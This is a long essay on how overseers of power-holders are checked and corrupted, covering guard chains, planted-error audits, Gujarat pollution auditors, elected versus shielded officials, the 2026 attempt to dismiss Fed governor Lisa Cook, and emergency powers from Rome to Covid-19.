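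Hurwicz gives a simple example of mutual checking. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The guards form a circle with nobody at the top, so each one is watched by another. Voters can complete a similar circle. The police protect citizens from criminals, elected officials supervise the police, and citizens can vote the officials out.

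The three guards succeed only if watching someone is enough to make him honest, which Hurwicz assumes. But he also describes a case in which self-interest may have been what exposed corruption. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials set up a sting operation and prosecuted the members who had taken bribes. Hurwicz thinks the officials probably did this because it helped their careers and protected them from blame.

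He also believes that some people won't take part in corruption and have enough power or prestige to discourage others. He calls them *intervenors*. If each official in a chain of four has an independent 20% chance of being one, the chain has a 59% chance of containing at least one. The real chance may be lower, because corrupt officials have good reason to keep such people out.

### Whether two knaves are better than one

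In *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, Farrant and Paganelli (2005) think that Hume's constitution doesn't need any intervenors, and that he hoped to control knaves with other knaves. Hume wrote that removing only some vices can make things worse, because one vice may be restraining another.

Hume thought members of the House of Commons left the crown's powers alone because they wanted the crown to give them offices. Farrant and Paganelli compare this to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone would do better if they all cooperated.

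Suppose each member would gain £1,000 if the Commons took over, and the king offers £200 to anyone who votes against the takeover. One vote rarely decides the result, so a member who expects the takeover to succeed can get £1,200 by voting against it and £1,000 by voting for it. If he expects it to fail, he can get £200 by voting against it and nothing by voting for it. Either way, he does better by voting against it, so a house full of knaves votes it down.

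Farrant and Paganelli use this reading to criticise Buchanan, who compared constitutional rules to a muzzle on a pet tiger. Unlike a muzzle, which works whatever the tiger wants, a constitutional rule works only if someone enforces it. They argue that Buchanan treats politicians as knaves but implicitly relies on angels to write and enforce the rules. Hume avoided this problem because he didn't think anyone had designed the British constitution. It came from centuries of bargaining between rivals, none of whom could write the rules alone. Hume thought anyone strong enough to do so would never give up power, and cited Oliver Cromwell as an example.

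This is a fair criticism of Buchanan, but Hume's answer is not much use to people who need a constitution now. A long struggle between knaves also does not always end in balance. France had centuries of conflict between kings and nobles, but in Hume's time it was an absolute monarchy.

The crown's bribes could also weaken the Commons' oversight of the king's government. A king who can pay members to vote against a takeover can also pay them to ignore his abuses, so two knaves can check each other only if neither can bribe the other.

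### Planting errors for the overseer to find

An overseer who takes no bribes may still be lazy. If the family pays its accountant for every problem she reports, she can invent some. If it pays her for clean reports, she can call everything clean, and if it pays her the same whatever she reports, she needn't open the books. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) suggests that the grantor should sometimes secretly tell the holder to misbehave, and pay the overseer only if her report matches the holder's instructions.

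For example, the family might tell the trustee to put a false invoice in the accounts in one month out of ten, chosen at random. The accountant knows about the arrangement but not which months the family has chosen. She gets £1,000 for reporting a false invoice that the family asked for, about £111 for reporting clean accounts in any other month, and nothing if her report is wrong. She would otherwise charge £100 for the work of checking the books.

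| What the accountant does | Pay in an ordinary month | Pay in a month with a planted invoice | Average gain after the cost of her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the books and reports honestly | £111 | £1,000 | £100 |
| Always reports clean accounts without looking | £111 | £0 | £100 |
| Always reports a false invoice without looking | £0 | £1,000 | £100 |

Guessing is no better for her than checking, and if the family pays slightly more for correct reports, checking becomes her best choice. The family can plant invoices less often if it raises the reward for finding one. If it planted one in only one month in a hundred, the reward would have to be £10,000, but her average pay would still be about £200 a month.

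The trustee has reason to be honest because someone is really reading his accounts. If he added a false invoice, the accountant would report it, thinking the family had planted it, and the family would know that it hadn't. But under the contract, the accountant would lose that month's pay for catching a real thief, so the scheme is fair to her only if real theft is rare.

Many organisations already use similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to the screens that airport inspectors watch. Police departments have left wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

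The family's scheme is weaker than the wallet test in one way, because the trustee knows which invoices are false. If he tells the accountant, she can collect her £200 a month without opening the books, and he can steal in the other months. Rahman concedes that his contracts don't prevent collusion. He describes a change to the payments that would discourage the worker from volunteering the secret, but it wouldn't stop the monitor from buying it. The family could avoid this by having a supplier send the false invoice without the trustee's knowledge.

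### How overseers end up on the same side

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows how much damage collusion can do even if each overseer can make deals only with the next one. The overseers in his model care only about money. Each can investigate the previous overseer, at a cost, and may accuse him truthfully or falsely.

If a trustee who is caught stealing must pay a £1,000 fine, the overseer who catches him needs a reward of at least £1,000, or he could pay her more to keep quiet. But she could then earn £1,000 by accusing an innocent trustee. If a second overseer always investigates her accusations and spots a false one 80% of the time, the fine for a false accusation must be at least £1,250 to deter her. The second overseer then needs a reward of at least £1,250 to refuse a bribe from her, which gives him a reason to make false accusations. If each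 reward has to be 25% larger than the last, the twenty-first overseer will need about £87,000.

Strulovici proves that if detection is imperfect and rewards can't grow without limit, nobody in such a chain investigates honestly. He also doubts that Hurwicz's circle of guards would avoid this problem, because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches him.

This result depends on overseers having no conscience. A thief who might meet an honest overseer can't be sure that a bribe will work, and he may be punished for offering it. Strulovici himself takes the result to show how much institutions depend on ethical people.

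Selfish people also find some secret deals harder to keep than others. The United States Department of Justice gives immunity to the first firm that reports its own price-fixing cartel, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Similarly, Hume's members of Parliament could take over only if hundreds of them resisted the crown's offers. In Strulovici's chain, only two people have to agree, and both gain from the deal. A grantor who relies on knaves to check each other should therefore ensure that any plot requires many people, and reward whoever reveals it.

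Overseers who already want the same thing can let an abuse pass without making a deal. Suppose a president's abuse succeeds only if both a court and a legislature let it pass, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the abuse has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the president's party controls both and they always decide the same way, the chance is 10%. A senator who cares more about his party than about the Senate may be glad to see the president win, although Madison assumed that senators would defend the Senate. This is more likely because, as Hume pointed out, party members can count on their own side's approval.

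Overseers may also depend on the person they oversee for their jobs or safety. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study what happens when a corrupt official can threaten whoever might report him. If the family investigates the trustee only when his clerk complains, he knows from any investigation that she complained, so he can threaten in advance to sack her if one happens. The family can protect her by also investigating at other times. If she complains in 10% of months, and the family investigates after every complaint and in 20% of the other months, only about 36% of investigations follow a complaint. But the family then has to pay for investigations it may not need.

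### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause serious pollution to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and could switch if it disliked the results. The rules barred auditors from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to ban anyone who filed false reports. But factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, which was usually less than the measurements would have cost.

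Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the factories under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
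- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because a suspiciously good result might attract attention. Under the new rules, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

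Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. So the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors. Who could hire and fire an auditor mattered most, and a grantor who looked only at the auditor's character would have missed it.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut theirs. These factories had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

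The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because each factory got either all of them or none. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support each other. Without the repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If factories chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

The engineering colleges were overseers too, and nobody in the experiment repeated their readings. But they were licensed for a different class of factory, so they could never be hired to audit the ones they were checking. Removing an overseer's reasons to lie can end the regress more cheaply than adding another overseer, though it doesn't rule out bribes. A family can do something similar by choosing the accountant itself and having her work checked occasionally by someone who will never want the trustee's business.

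### When a bad overseer is worse than none

The old audits in Gujarat did little direct harm because the regulator knew they were unreliable and mostly ignored them. If it had believed them, it might have stopped inspecting factories that were breaking the law. A bad overseer can also obstruct good work, as seems to have happened in Punjab, Pakistan.

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought ordinary supplies, such as paper and pens, for public offices, and normally needed a government monitor to approve a purchase before the seller could be paid. The researchers randomly gave some officers more freedom to buy without the monitor's approval, some a bonus for good performance, some both, and some neither.

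Giving officers more freedom, with no other change, reduced the prices they paid by about 9% without reducing quality. If the monitors had mostly been preventing theft, prices should have risen. Prices fell more where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. One likely reason is that sellers charge more when they expect to wait months for their money.

Bonuses had little effect overall, but they worked where the monitors didn't cause delays. An officer who wants to save money can't do much about a monitor who delays his paperwork. Where approvals came promptly, the officer's own effort mattered more, so rewarding it had more effect.

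The family can use its own test to tell when an accountant does more harm than good. If she reduces the benefit of a good trustee by *k* and prevents a share *d* of the harm *H* that a bad one would do, the family is better off without her when *tk* is greater than (1 − *t*)*dH*. Suppose the trustee is 95% likely to be reliable, the accountant's delays and demands for bribes reduce a good trustee's benefit by £3,000, and she prevents only a tenth of the harm from a bad one. The arrangement would then be worth £2,600 on average, compared with £5,000 without her and £7,650 with the honest, prompt accountant from the earlier example.

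The more reliable the person holding power, the more harm a bad overseer does, because she has less abuse to prevent and more good work to obstruct. The results in Punjab concern purchases such as paper and pens, which are cheap and easy to price, so an officer can't steal much on any one purchase and someone can check the price later. They don't show that a government should let officials award large building contracts without approval.

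The monitors in Punjab could delay purchases because officers needed their approval first. An auditor who arrives after a purchase can still threaten to file a false report, but he can't hold up the purchase. When a grantor doubts the overseer and can easily reverse bad decisions, it is safer to have the overseer review decisions afterwards. If a bad decision can't be undone, someone has to be able to stop it in advance, and the grantor needs to choose that person almost as carefully as the holder of the power.

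## Deciding which offices should be shielded from removal

Grantors usually want to be able to dismiss a holder who does badly, but sometimes they give up that ability on purpose. A United States federal judge can stay in office for life. A governor of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, serves a 14-year term, which the president can end early only "for cause". Shielding officials like this can keep bad ones in office, and the voters in Kartik and colleagues' model found good politicians only by repeatedly replacing bad ones. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole asked when shielding officials is worthwhile despite this drawback.

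The model covers two terms, with one decision in each. A town might have to choose between two flood defences in the first term and two hospital plans in the second. Voters think one option has a probability *p* of being right, where *p* is more than half, so that option is the popular one. Officials know which option is right. With probability *π*, an official shares the voters' interests and prefers the right option; otherwise she prefers the wrong one. Each right decision is worth 1 to voters and each wrong one is worth 0.

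Voters could make both decisions themselves by referendum. They could leave both to an official who stays for two terms whatever she does. Maskin and Tirole call this official a judge, although they think most of their conclusions also apply to appointed bureaucrats. Or voters could choose a politician, who has to win an election before she can make the second decision.

### Why a politician might do what she knows is wrong

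Suppose a politician values making the decision she prefers at 10, and holding office at another 5 each term. She values benefits next term at 90% of what they would be worth now. If she makes an unpopular decision and loses the election, she gets the 10. If she makes the popular decision against her own judgement, she gives up the 10 but wins a second term, which is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 to her now. So she makes the popular decision, even if she shares the voters' interests and knows they are mistaken.

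This is *pandering*, which means doing what the overseers believe is right, against one's own better information, to keep office. Whether the official panders depends on how much she wants the job. If holding office were worth only 0.5 to her, a second term would be worth 9.45, and she would follow her own judgement.

It also depends on the decision. If she had to decide whether to go to war, making the choice she believed in might be worth 20 to her, and she wouldn't give that up for a second term worth 13.5. Maskin and Tirole therefore think elected politicians, rather than judges, should make the most important decisions, though a referendum may sometimes be better.

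### What the power to remove is worth

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *π* is 0.7, and voters won't learn whether the first decision was right until after the election.

| Who decides | First decision | Second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| A judge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| A politician who cares most about office | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| A politician who cares most about the decision | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.44 |

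The judge does better than the referendum because these voters are better at choosing people than at choosing policies. If they were right about policies 80% of the time, referendums would give them 1.6 and they wouldn't need an official.

The politician who cares most about office makes the popular decision first, the same one a referendum would produce. She has no later election when she makes the second decision, so she does what she likes, as a judge would. Voters get one decision of each kind, but they would do at least as well with two of the better kind. They also learn nothing about her from the first decision, because every politician who wanted the job that much would have made it.

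When a politician cares most about the decision, her choice is evidence of whether she shares the voters' interests. Out of 100 such politicians, 54 would choose the popular option, and 42 of them (78%) would share the voters' interests. The other 46 would choose the unpopular option, and 28 of them (61%) would share the voters' interests. An untried challenger has a 70% chance of sharing them, so voters keep the politicians who chose the popular option and dismiss the others. About 74 of the 100 second decisions are then right.

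This is only slightly better than having a judge, and 28 politicians lose office for making the right decision. The election helps voters select officials but doesn't make any of them behave better.

Elections are much more useful if voters find out in time what the right decision was. For the politician whose second term is worth 13.5, a 13% chance that voters will find out is enough to make elections better than a judge. Some politicians with bad aims then make the right decision because they fear exposure. If the chance is above about 74%, all of them do, and the total rises to 1.7. The case for shielding an office is therefore strongest where results take longer than a term to appear.

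Independent auditors can help voters find out sooner whether a politician has pandered to them. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that auditors of elected officials rarely face election because an elected auditor might pander to the same voters and fail to expose a politician who had done so.

### Technical questions

So far the officials have known the right answer without effort. Suppose an official must now put in 1 unit of effort to find out which flood defence is better. If she doesn't, she will choose the popular one. If she does, there is a 40% chance she will learn that the unpopular one is better.

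For a judge who shares the voters' interests, choosing the unpopular option when it is right is worth 10. Finding out whether it is right is therefore worth 4 on average, so she does the work. A politician who would get only 0.5 from holding office wouldn't pander if finding out took no work. But if she learns that the unpopular option is right and chooses it, she gains 10 and loses a second term worth about 8.5, after allowing for the work she would do in it. Finding out is worth only about 0.6 to her on average, which is too little to justify the work, so she makes the popular choice without looking.

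Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials. Voters know least about these questions, so *p* is close to a half and pandering does the most damage. A politician who wants to stay in office may spend her effort on opinion polls instead of on the technical question.

Studies of elected judges and regulators show that elections change what officials do, but not always that the change is for the worse. Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne found that workers file more discrimination charges against employers in American states where judges have to win re-election, probably because those judges award more generous damages. The generous awards could be pandering, but appointed judges might have been awarding too little. Besley and Stephen Coate found lower electricity prices in states that elect their regulators. Customers notice low prices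 immediately, but they may take years to notice that a company has stopped maintaining its power lines, so prices alone can't show whether elected regulators are better.

### Protecting a minority

What most voters want may also do more harm than good overall. Suppose a majority wants a reservoir in a valley. Building it has a net benefit of 1 if it would only inconvenience the valley's residents, and a net harm of 4 if it would ruin them. Half of the officials always side with the majority, a fifth side with the residents, and the remaining three-tenths do what is best overall.

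The table gives the total value of two such decisions, using Maskin and Tirole's formulas and assuming that politicians don't pander.

| Chance that building would ruin the minority | Referendum | Politician | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.00 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 3% | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

When the risk to the valley is high, the judge does best. The majority dismisses any politician who blocks a reservoir, even for a good reason, and her replacement is more likely to allow the next reservoir. When the risk is moderate, the politician does best, because some judges would block every reservoir and nobody could remove them. When the risk is very low, voters may as well decide for themselves.

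Alexander Hamilton argued for giving judges permanent tenure because minorities and the constitution were in danger, and nothing else would do as much for judges' independence. Maskin and Tirole interpret the United States Constitution as assigning the riskiest decisions to such judges. A law that may violate a constitutional guarantee probably endangers a minority, so the federal courts decide those cases and elected politicians decide the rest. But the courts also decide what the guarantees cover, so judges who want more power can find guarantees at stake in more cases.

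### Why judges should have fewer choices

Maskin and Tirole think that officials whom nobody can remove should have less discretion than politicians. In the earlier example, a judge who could do as she liked would average 0.70 per decision, and a politician who doesn't pander would average 0.72. If following the existing rules is worth 0.71, voters should make the judge follow them but let the politician choose. The politician's choices help voters decide whether to keep her. Voters would learn just as much from a judge's choices, but couldn't act on what they learned.

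In *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, Maskin (2010) gave a second reason: a permanent appointment is a bigger gamble. A judge who serves both terms has a 30% chance of making two wrong decisions. If two judges served one term each, the chance that both were wrong would be only 9%, although the average result would be the same. Voters who particularly want to avoid two failures in a row should limit how much depends on one appointment. A court or central bank can also reduce this risk by having several members who take office at different times.

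Judges have narrow powers. The U.S. Supreme Court can hear only the cases people bring to it and has to decide them under existing law, while Congress can take up any subject it likes. Judges usually have to explain their rulings, and the losing side in a lower court can appeal. A higher court can overturn a judge's ruling without affecting her job or her pay.

American law also separates a judge's rulings from her conduct. Anyone can file a complaint that a federal judge has taken favours or abused her staff, but a chief judge can dismiss one that is about whether a ruling was correct. Congress can impeach judges for serious misconduct. In 1804 the House impeached Samuel Chase, a Supreme Court justice, largely over how he had conducted trials. The Senate acquitted him, and lawyers usually treat his acquittal as a precedent against removing judges for their rulings.

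### Why governments shield central bankers

A central bank sets interest rates, which affect how much people borrow and spend, and so how fast prices rise. The subject is technical, and the full effect of a change may take more than a year to appear. A politician facing an election could cut rates, take credit for the cheap loans, and leave someone else to deal with the inflation. Maskin and Tirole favour shielding an official under these conditions. In their model, the importance of interest rates counts against shielding, but a central bank mostly makes small changes rather than one historic decision.

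The economist Kenneth Rogoff gave a different argument in 1985, which works even if everyone is well informed. Workers agree their wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. A little extra inflation then makes labour cheaper for employers, who hire more people. A central banker who wants what voters want will be tempted to create that inflation. But workers can predict this and ask for higher wages, so prices rise faster without any increase in employment. Promising low inflation won't help, because once wages are fixed the voters themselves would want her to break the promise.

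Rogoff's solution was to appoint an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than voters do. But she shouldn't care only about inflation, because she also has to protect jobs when something unexpected happens, such as a jump in oil prices.

A simple version of his model shows the trade-off. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises employment by one point, and unexpected events typically move employment by two points in either direction. Voters want employment two points above its normal level. Their loss is the square of employment's distance from that target plus the square of inflation.

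| How much the banker dislikes inflation | Average inflation | Voters' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| As much as voters do | 2% | 10.0 |
| Three times as much | 0.7% | 6.9 |
| She cares about nothing else | 0% | 8.0 |

So voters do best with a banker who disagrees with them, whereas in Maskin and Tirole's model an official who wants something different only does harm. The banker also needs protection from the voters. Once workers have agreed their wages, voters could gain for a while by replacing her with someone more lenient, and workers who expected this would ask for higher wages from the start.

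Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. This fits Rogoff's argument but doesn't prove it, because a country that hates inflation may both keep it low and make its central bank independent.

### Tucker's conditions

Politicians break promises about taxes too, but few people would let an independent board set them. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, explains the difference in *Unelected Power* (2018). He thinks a legislature should give power to officials shielded from everyday politics only if:

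- it can state the goal clearly
- society's preferences about the goal are fairly settled
- politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy themselves
- there is good reason to expect the officials' methods to work
- the officials wouldn't have to make major choices about values or about who gets what

Taxes fail the last condition, because setting them means deciding who pays. Interest rates mostly meet it. Raising them hurts borrowers and helps savers, but a central bank trying to control inflation doesn't raise them for that reason. Lending to some industries and not others would be harder to justify.

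Tucker also wants the legislature to set the limits of the officials' powers and say how they must reach decisions. He thinks the officials should publish the principles they follow and enough information for others to judge their work. And he wants everyone to know beforehand what will happen if an emergency takes the officials beyond their mandate.

The Federal Reserve meets many of these requirements. Congress has told it to aim for maximum employment and stable prices. It announces how each member voted on interest rates, publishes minutes of the discussion, and sends its chair to answer questions in Congress. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Nobody can appeal an interest-rate decision as they could a lower court's ruling, so the mandate and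 the published reasons matter more. Congress can still change the law if it thinks the whole policy is wrong.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

If an official can be dismissed for misconduct but not for her decisions, her protection depends on how misconduct is defined. A president who dislikes how she votes can look for something else to accuse her of.

In August 2025, President Donald Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried to fire a governor before. He alleged that in 2021, before joining the board, she had committed fraud by claiming two properties as her main home in mortgage applications. Cook denies wrongdoing, and KSAT's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in October 2026 that she had not faced criminal charges. In a statement quoted in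 Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), she called the allegation a "manufactured pretext" and said Trump wanted her out because she had resisted political pressure over interest rates.

A district court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. The majority rejected the government's claim that only the president could decide what counted as cause. It held that he must tell a governor what evidence he has and let her respond before he dismisses her. It also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to her work. Without that threshold, a president could use almost any mistake as an excuse to dismiss a governor, and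 governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

The Court did not decide whether Trump had cause to dismiss Cook. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can remove senior executive officials at will. The Court based the exception largely on the independence of the country's first national banks. Maskin and Tirole would instead consider how technical an agency's decisions are and how soon voters can judge them. On those grounds, some newer agencies might deserve protection too.

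The ruling left Trump free to try again if he followed the proper procedure. In October he set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to report on whether there was cause. One member, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, has often repeated Trump's criticisms of the Federal Reserve. Trump had also appointed the other two to government posts. The committee planned a closed hearing for 5 November and later moved it to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026).

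On 17 November, Cook refused to take part in the White House hearing. Her lawyer said the panel seemed to be covering for a decision Trump had already made, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The White House had threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her.

The pressure hasn't had an obvious effect on interest rates. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, whose 12 voting members include Cook, raised them unanimously in September. In early December, The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reported that another rise was likely, although Trump was still asking for cuts. But published votes can't show whether any member would have wanted a larger rise if Cook's job had been safe.

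In early December 2026, Cook was still a governor and the hearing had not taken place. If the committee finds cause and Trump dismisses her again, the courts may have to decide whether a false statement on a mortgage application, made before she took office, is serious enough to end a 14-year term.

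## Granting emergency power that cannot be checked in time

Suppose a river is about to flood the child's farm while the family's accountant is on a long flight. The trustee has an hour to either hire trucks and move the cattle or sell them to whoever will collect them. The cattle will drown if he has to wait for the accountant's approval, but if he can act without it, he could sell them cheaply to a friend and blame the flood.

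Governments face a similar problem in invasions and epidemics. Many respond by declaring a *state of emergency*, which temporarily gives the executive extra powers and usually weakens the legislature, the courts or citizens' rights. Others may not be able to check how the executive uses those powers until some of the harm is irreversible. Whoever grants the powers therefore has to set their limits before the emergency begins.

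### How the Romans limited a dictator

The Roman Republic normally divided its highest office between two consuls, who served for a year. In an emergency it could put one man, called a *dictator*, above them both. One consul named the dictator, usually on the advice of the Senate, a council made up largely of former officials. The Senate often suggested whom to choose. The consul named him in a ritual at night and did not need the other consul's agreement. The dictator then chose a deputy and asked an assembly of citizens to confirm his authority.

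A Roman consul appointed a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war, holding elections or hammering a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. Custom required the dictator to resign as soon as he had finished. Appianus, in *Civil Wars*, describes the dictatorship as an office for the worst emergencies, limited to six months. Modern historians doubt the limit was that firm, because some recorded dictatorships don't fit it.

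The dictator's power had some limits. He couldn't take money from the treasury without the Senate's permission, and the consuls stayed in office, though under his orders. Ancient sources disagree about whether the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, kept their veto, and whether anyone could prosecute a dictator afterwards. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius Capitolinus became dictator to hammer in the nail and started raising troops for a war. His opponents forced him to resign before he could fight it, and prosecuted him the next year.

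### What Sulla and Caesar removed

The Romans had appointed no dictator for 120 years when Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the office in 82 BC. Both consuls were dead, so the Senate chose an interim official, Valerius Flaccus, to hold elections. According to Appianus's *Civil Wars*, Sulla wrote to Flaccus recommending a dictator instead, who would have no fixed term and would stay until the city, Italy and the government were stable. Appianus calls the vote that followed a "pretence of an election".

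| Limit | Earlier dictators | Sulla | Julius Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to have one | Usually the Senate and a consul | An assembly, at Sulla's request | Mainly his own supporters |
| Task | One specific job | Writing laws and rebuilding the state | At first holding elections, later governing |
| Term | Six months at most, or until he finished the job | None | Eleven days, then a year, then ten years, then life |
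| Prosecution afterwards | Perhaps possible | Immunity for past and future acts | Never arose, because assassins killed him in office |

Sulla had many of his enemies killed, but he gave up the dictatorship after about three years. Caesar never gave up his.

Sulla and Caesar already had armies willing to march on Rome. Earlier dictators had mostly led citizens who went home after a short campaign, but these soldiers had served for years and relied on their general for land and plunder. The old limits may have lasted partly because no earlier dictator had the means to break them.

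### Why the person who declares an emergency shouldn't gain from it

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, distinguish deciding that there is an emergency from using emergency powers. The Romans gave these jobs to different people. A consul who named a dictator came under the dictator's orders, so he had little reason to invent an emergency.

Suppose emergency powers would prevent 50 units of harm if a threat is real, and would do 20 units of harm whether it is real or not. Declaring an emergency is worthwhile if the chance of a real threat is above 20/50, or 40%. A president who cares about the public but also gains 15 units from the extra power will declare one if the chance is above 10%. If he gains more than 20, he will declare one even if there is no threat.

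Someone who loses by the declaration may instead wait too long to make it. A legislature that would lose 10 in influence would wait until the chance was above 60%. It could also try to sabotage the appointment. In 249 BC the Senate told a consul who had just lost a naval battle to name a dictator. He named one of his own lowborn subordinates, who resigned after an outcry.

Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president, after consulting other officials, decide that there is an emergency and use emergency powers himself. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in April 1961, when generals in Algeria attempted a coup. The coup collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

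In what Ferejohn and Pasquino call the legislative model, the legislature watches how the executive uses its powers, investigates abuses and decides whether to extend them. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would make each extension harder to get. A simple majority could approve the first few months, but later extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A small opposition could therefore end emergency powers that had lasted too long, but it could also end them while the emergency was still real.

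### Whether rules can bind anyone in an emergency

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides writers on the subject into legalists, who want the law to provide for emergencies, and extralegalists, who think a serious enough crisis requires governments to go outside it. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, gave the extralegalists their best-known argument. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". Lawmakers can't list every possible emergency or say what each will require, so someone has to decide when the ordinary rules no longer apply, and Schmitt thought no rule could bind that person.

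But the Romans also judged each threat as it came, without listing emergencies in advance. They had already settled who would judge it and what the dictator couldn't do. A family can similarly forbid the trustee to sell the land during a flood, even if it can't predict every flood.

Schmitt could reply that such arrangements break down when people disagree. In 133 BC many senators wanted a consul to use force against Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune whose land reforms they opposed. The consul refused, so a group of senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death. The killing shows that people can ignore the rules in a crisis, but Schmitt claimed more than that. Rules can also restrain a ruler by setting a point at which everyone else should stop obeying him. If a general's emergency command ends on 30 June, each of his officers knows on 1 July that the general's orders are no longer lawful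 and that the other officers know it too.

A check on emergency power can fail if the person using the power can dismiss the people who check it, as happened in Germany in 1930. The 1919 constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let parliament cancel them. When parliament cancelled some that July, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decrees again.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Vermeule make the more moderate claim that legislatures and courts know too little and act too slowly to restrain a modern president in a crisis, so they usually give him what he wants. In 2008, for example, Congress took about two weeks to let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on rescuing banks. Posner and Vermeule believe that politics restrains presidents more than law does, because presidents need public support. A president who wants people to trust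 him may even limit himself, perhaps by appointing members of the other party.

But political restraint depends partly on law. Voters can punish a president only if the election takes place and journalists can report what he did. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) describes how Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people in 2020 and then argued that parliament couldn't meet, so the emergency began without the parliamentary approval that the constitution required.

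In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) also defend checks during emergencies. They argue that executives make more legitimate and better-reasoned decisions when other institutions check them, especially if nobody yet knows the best response. Their argument is stronger for a two-year epidemic than for an attack that ends overnight.

### What emergency constitutions do in practice

About nine in ten countries have emergency rules in their constitutions. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, score these rules from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rules that make it easier to declare an emergency or give the executive more power during one. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. About 81% of these constitutions let the head of state declare an emergency, and 56% require someone else to approve it. Only about 36% limit how long it can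 last and require the legislature to approve an extension, up from less than 19% in 1979.

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over Covid-19. In their 2021 study, Bjørnskov and Voigt followed 158 countries day by day and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if their constitution gave them more additional powers during one. This fits the example of the president who gains from declaring an emergency. They also conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their results contradict this, because governments were more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose.

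Strict emergency rules may also lead governments to use other powers instead. Among democracies whose emergency rules gave the executive little power, 79% of those with weak decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41% of those with strong decree powers. India ordered a national lockdown by decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament.

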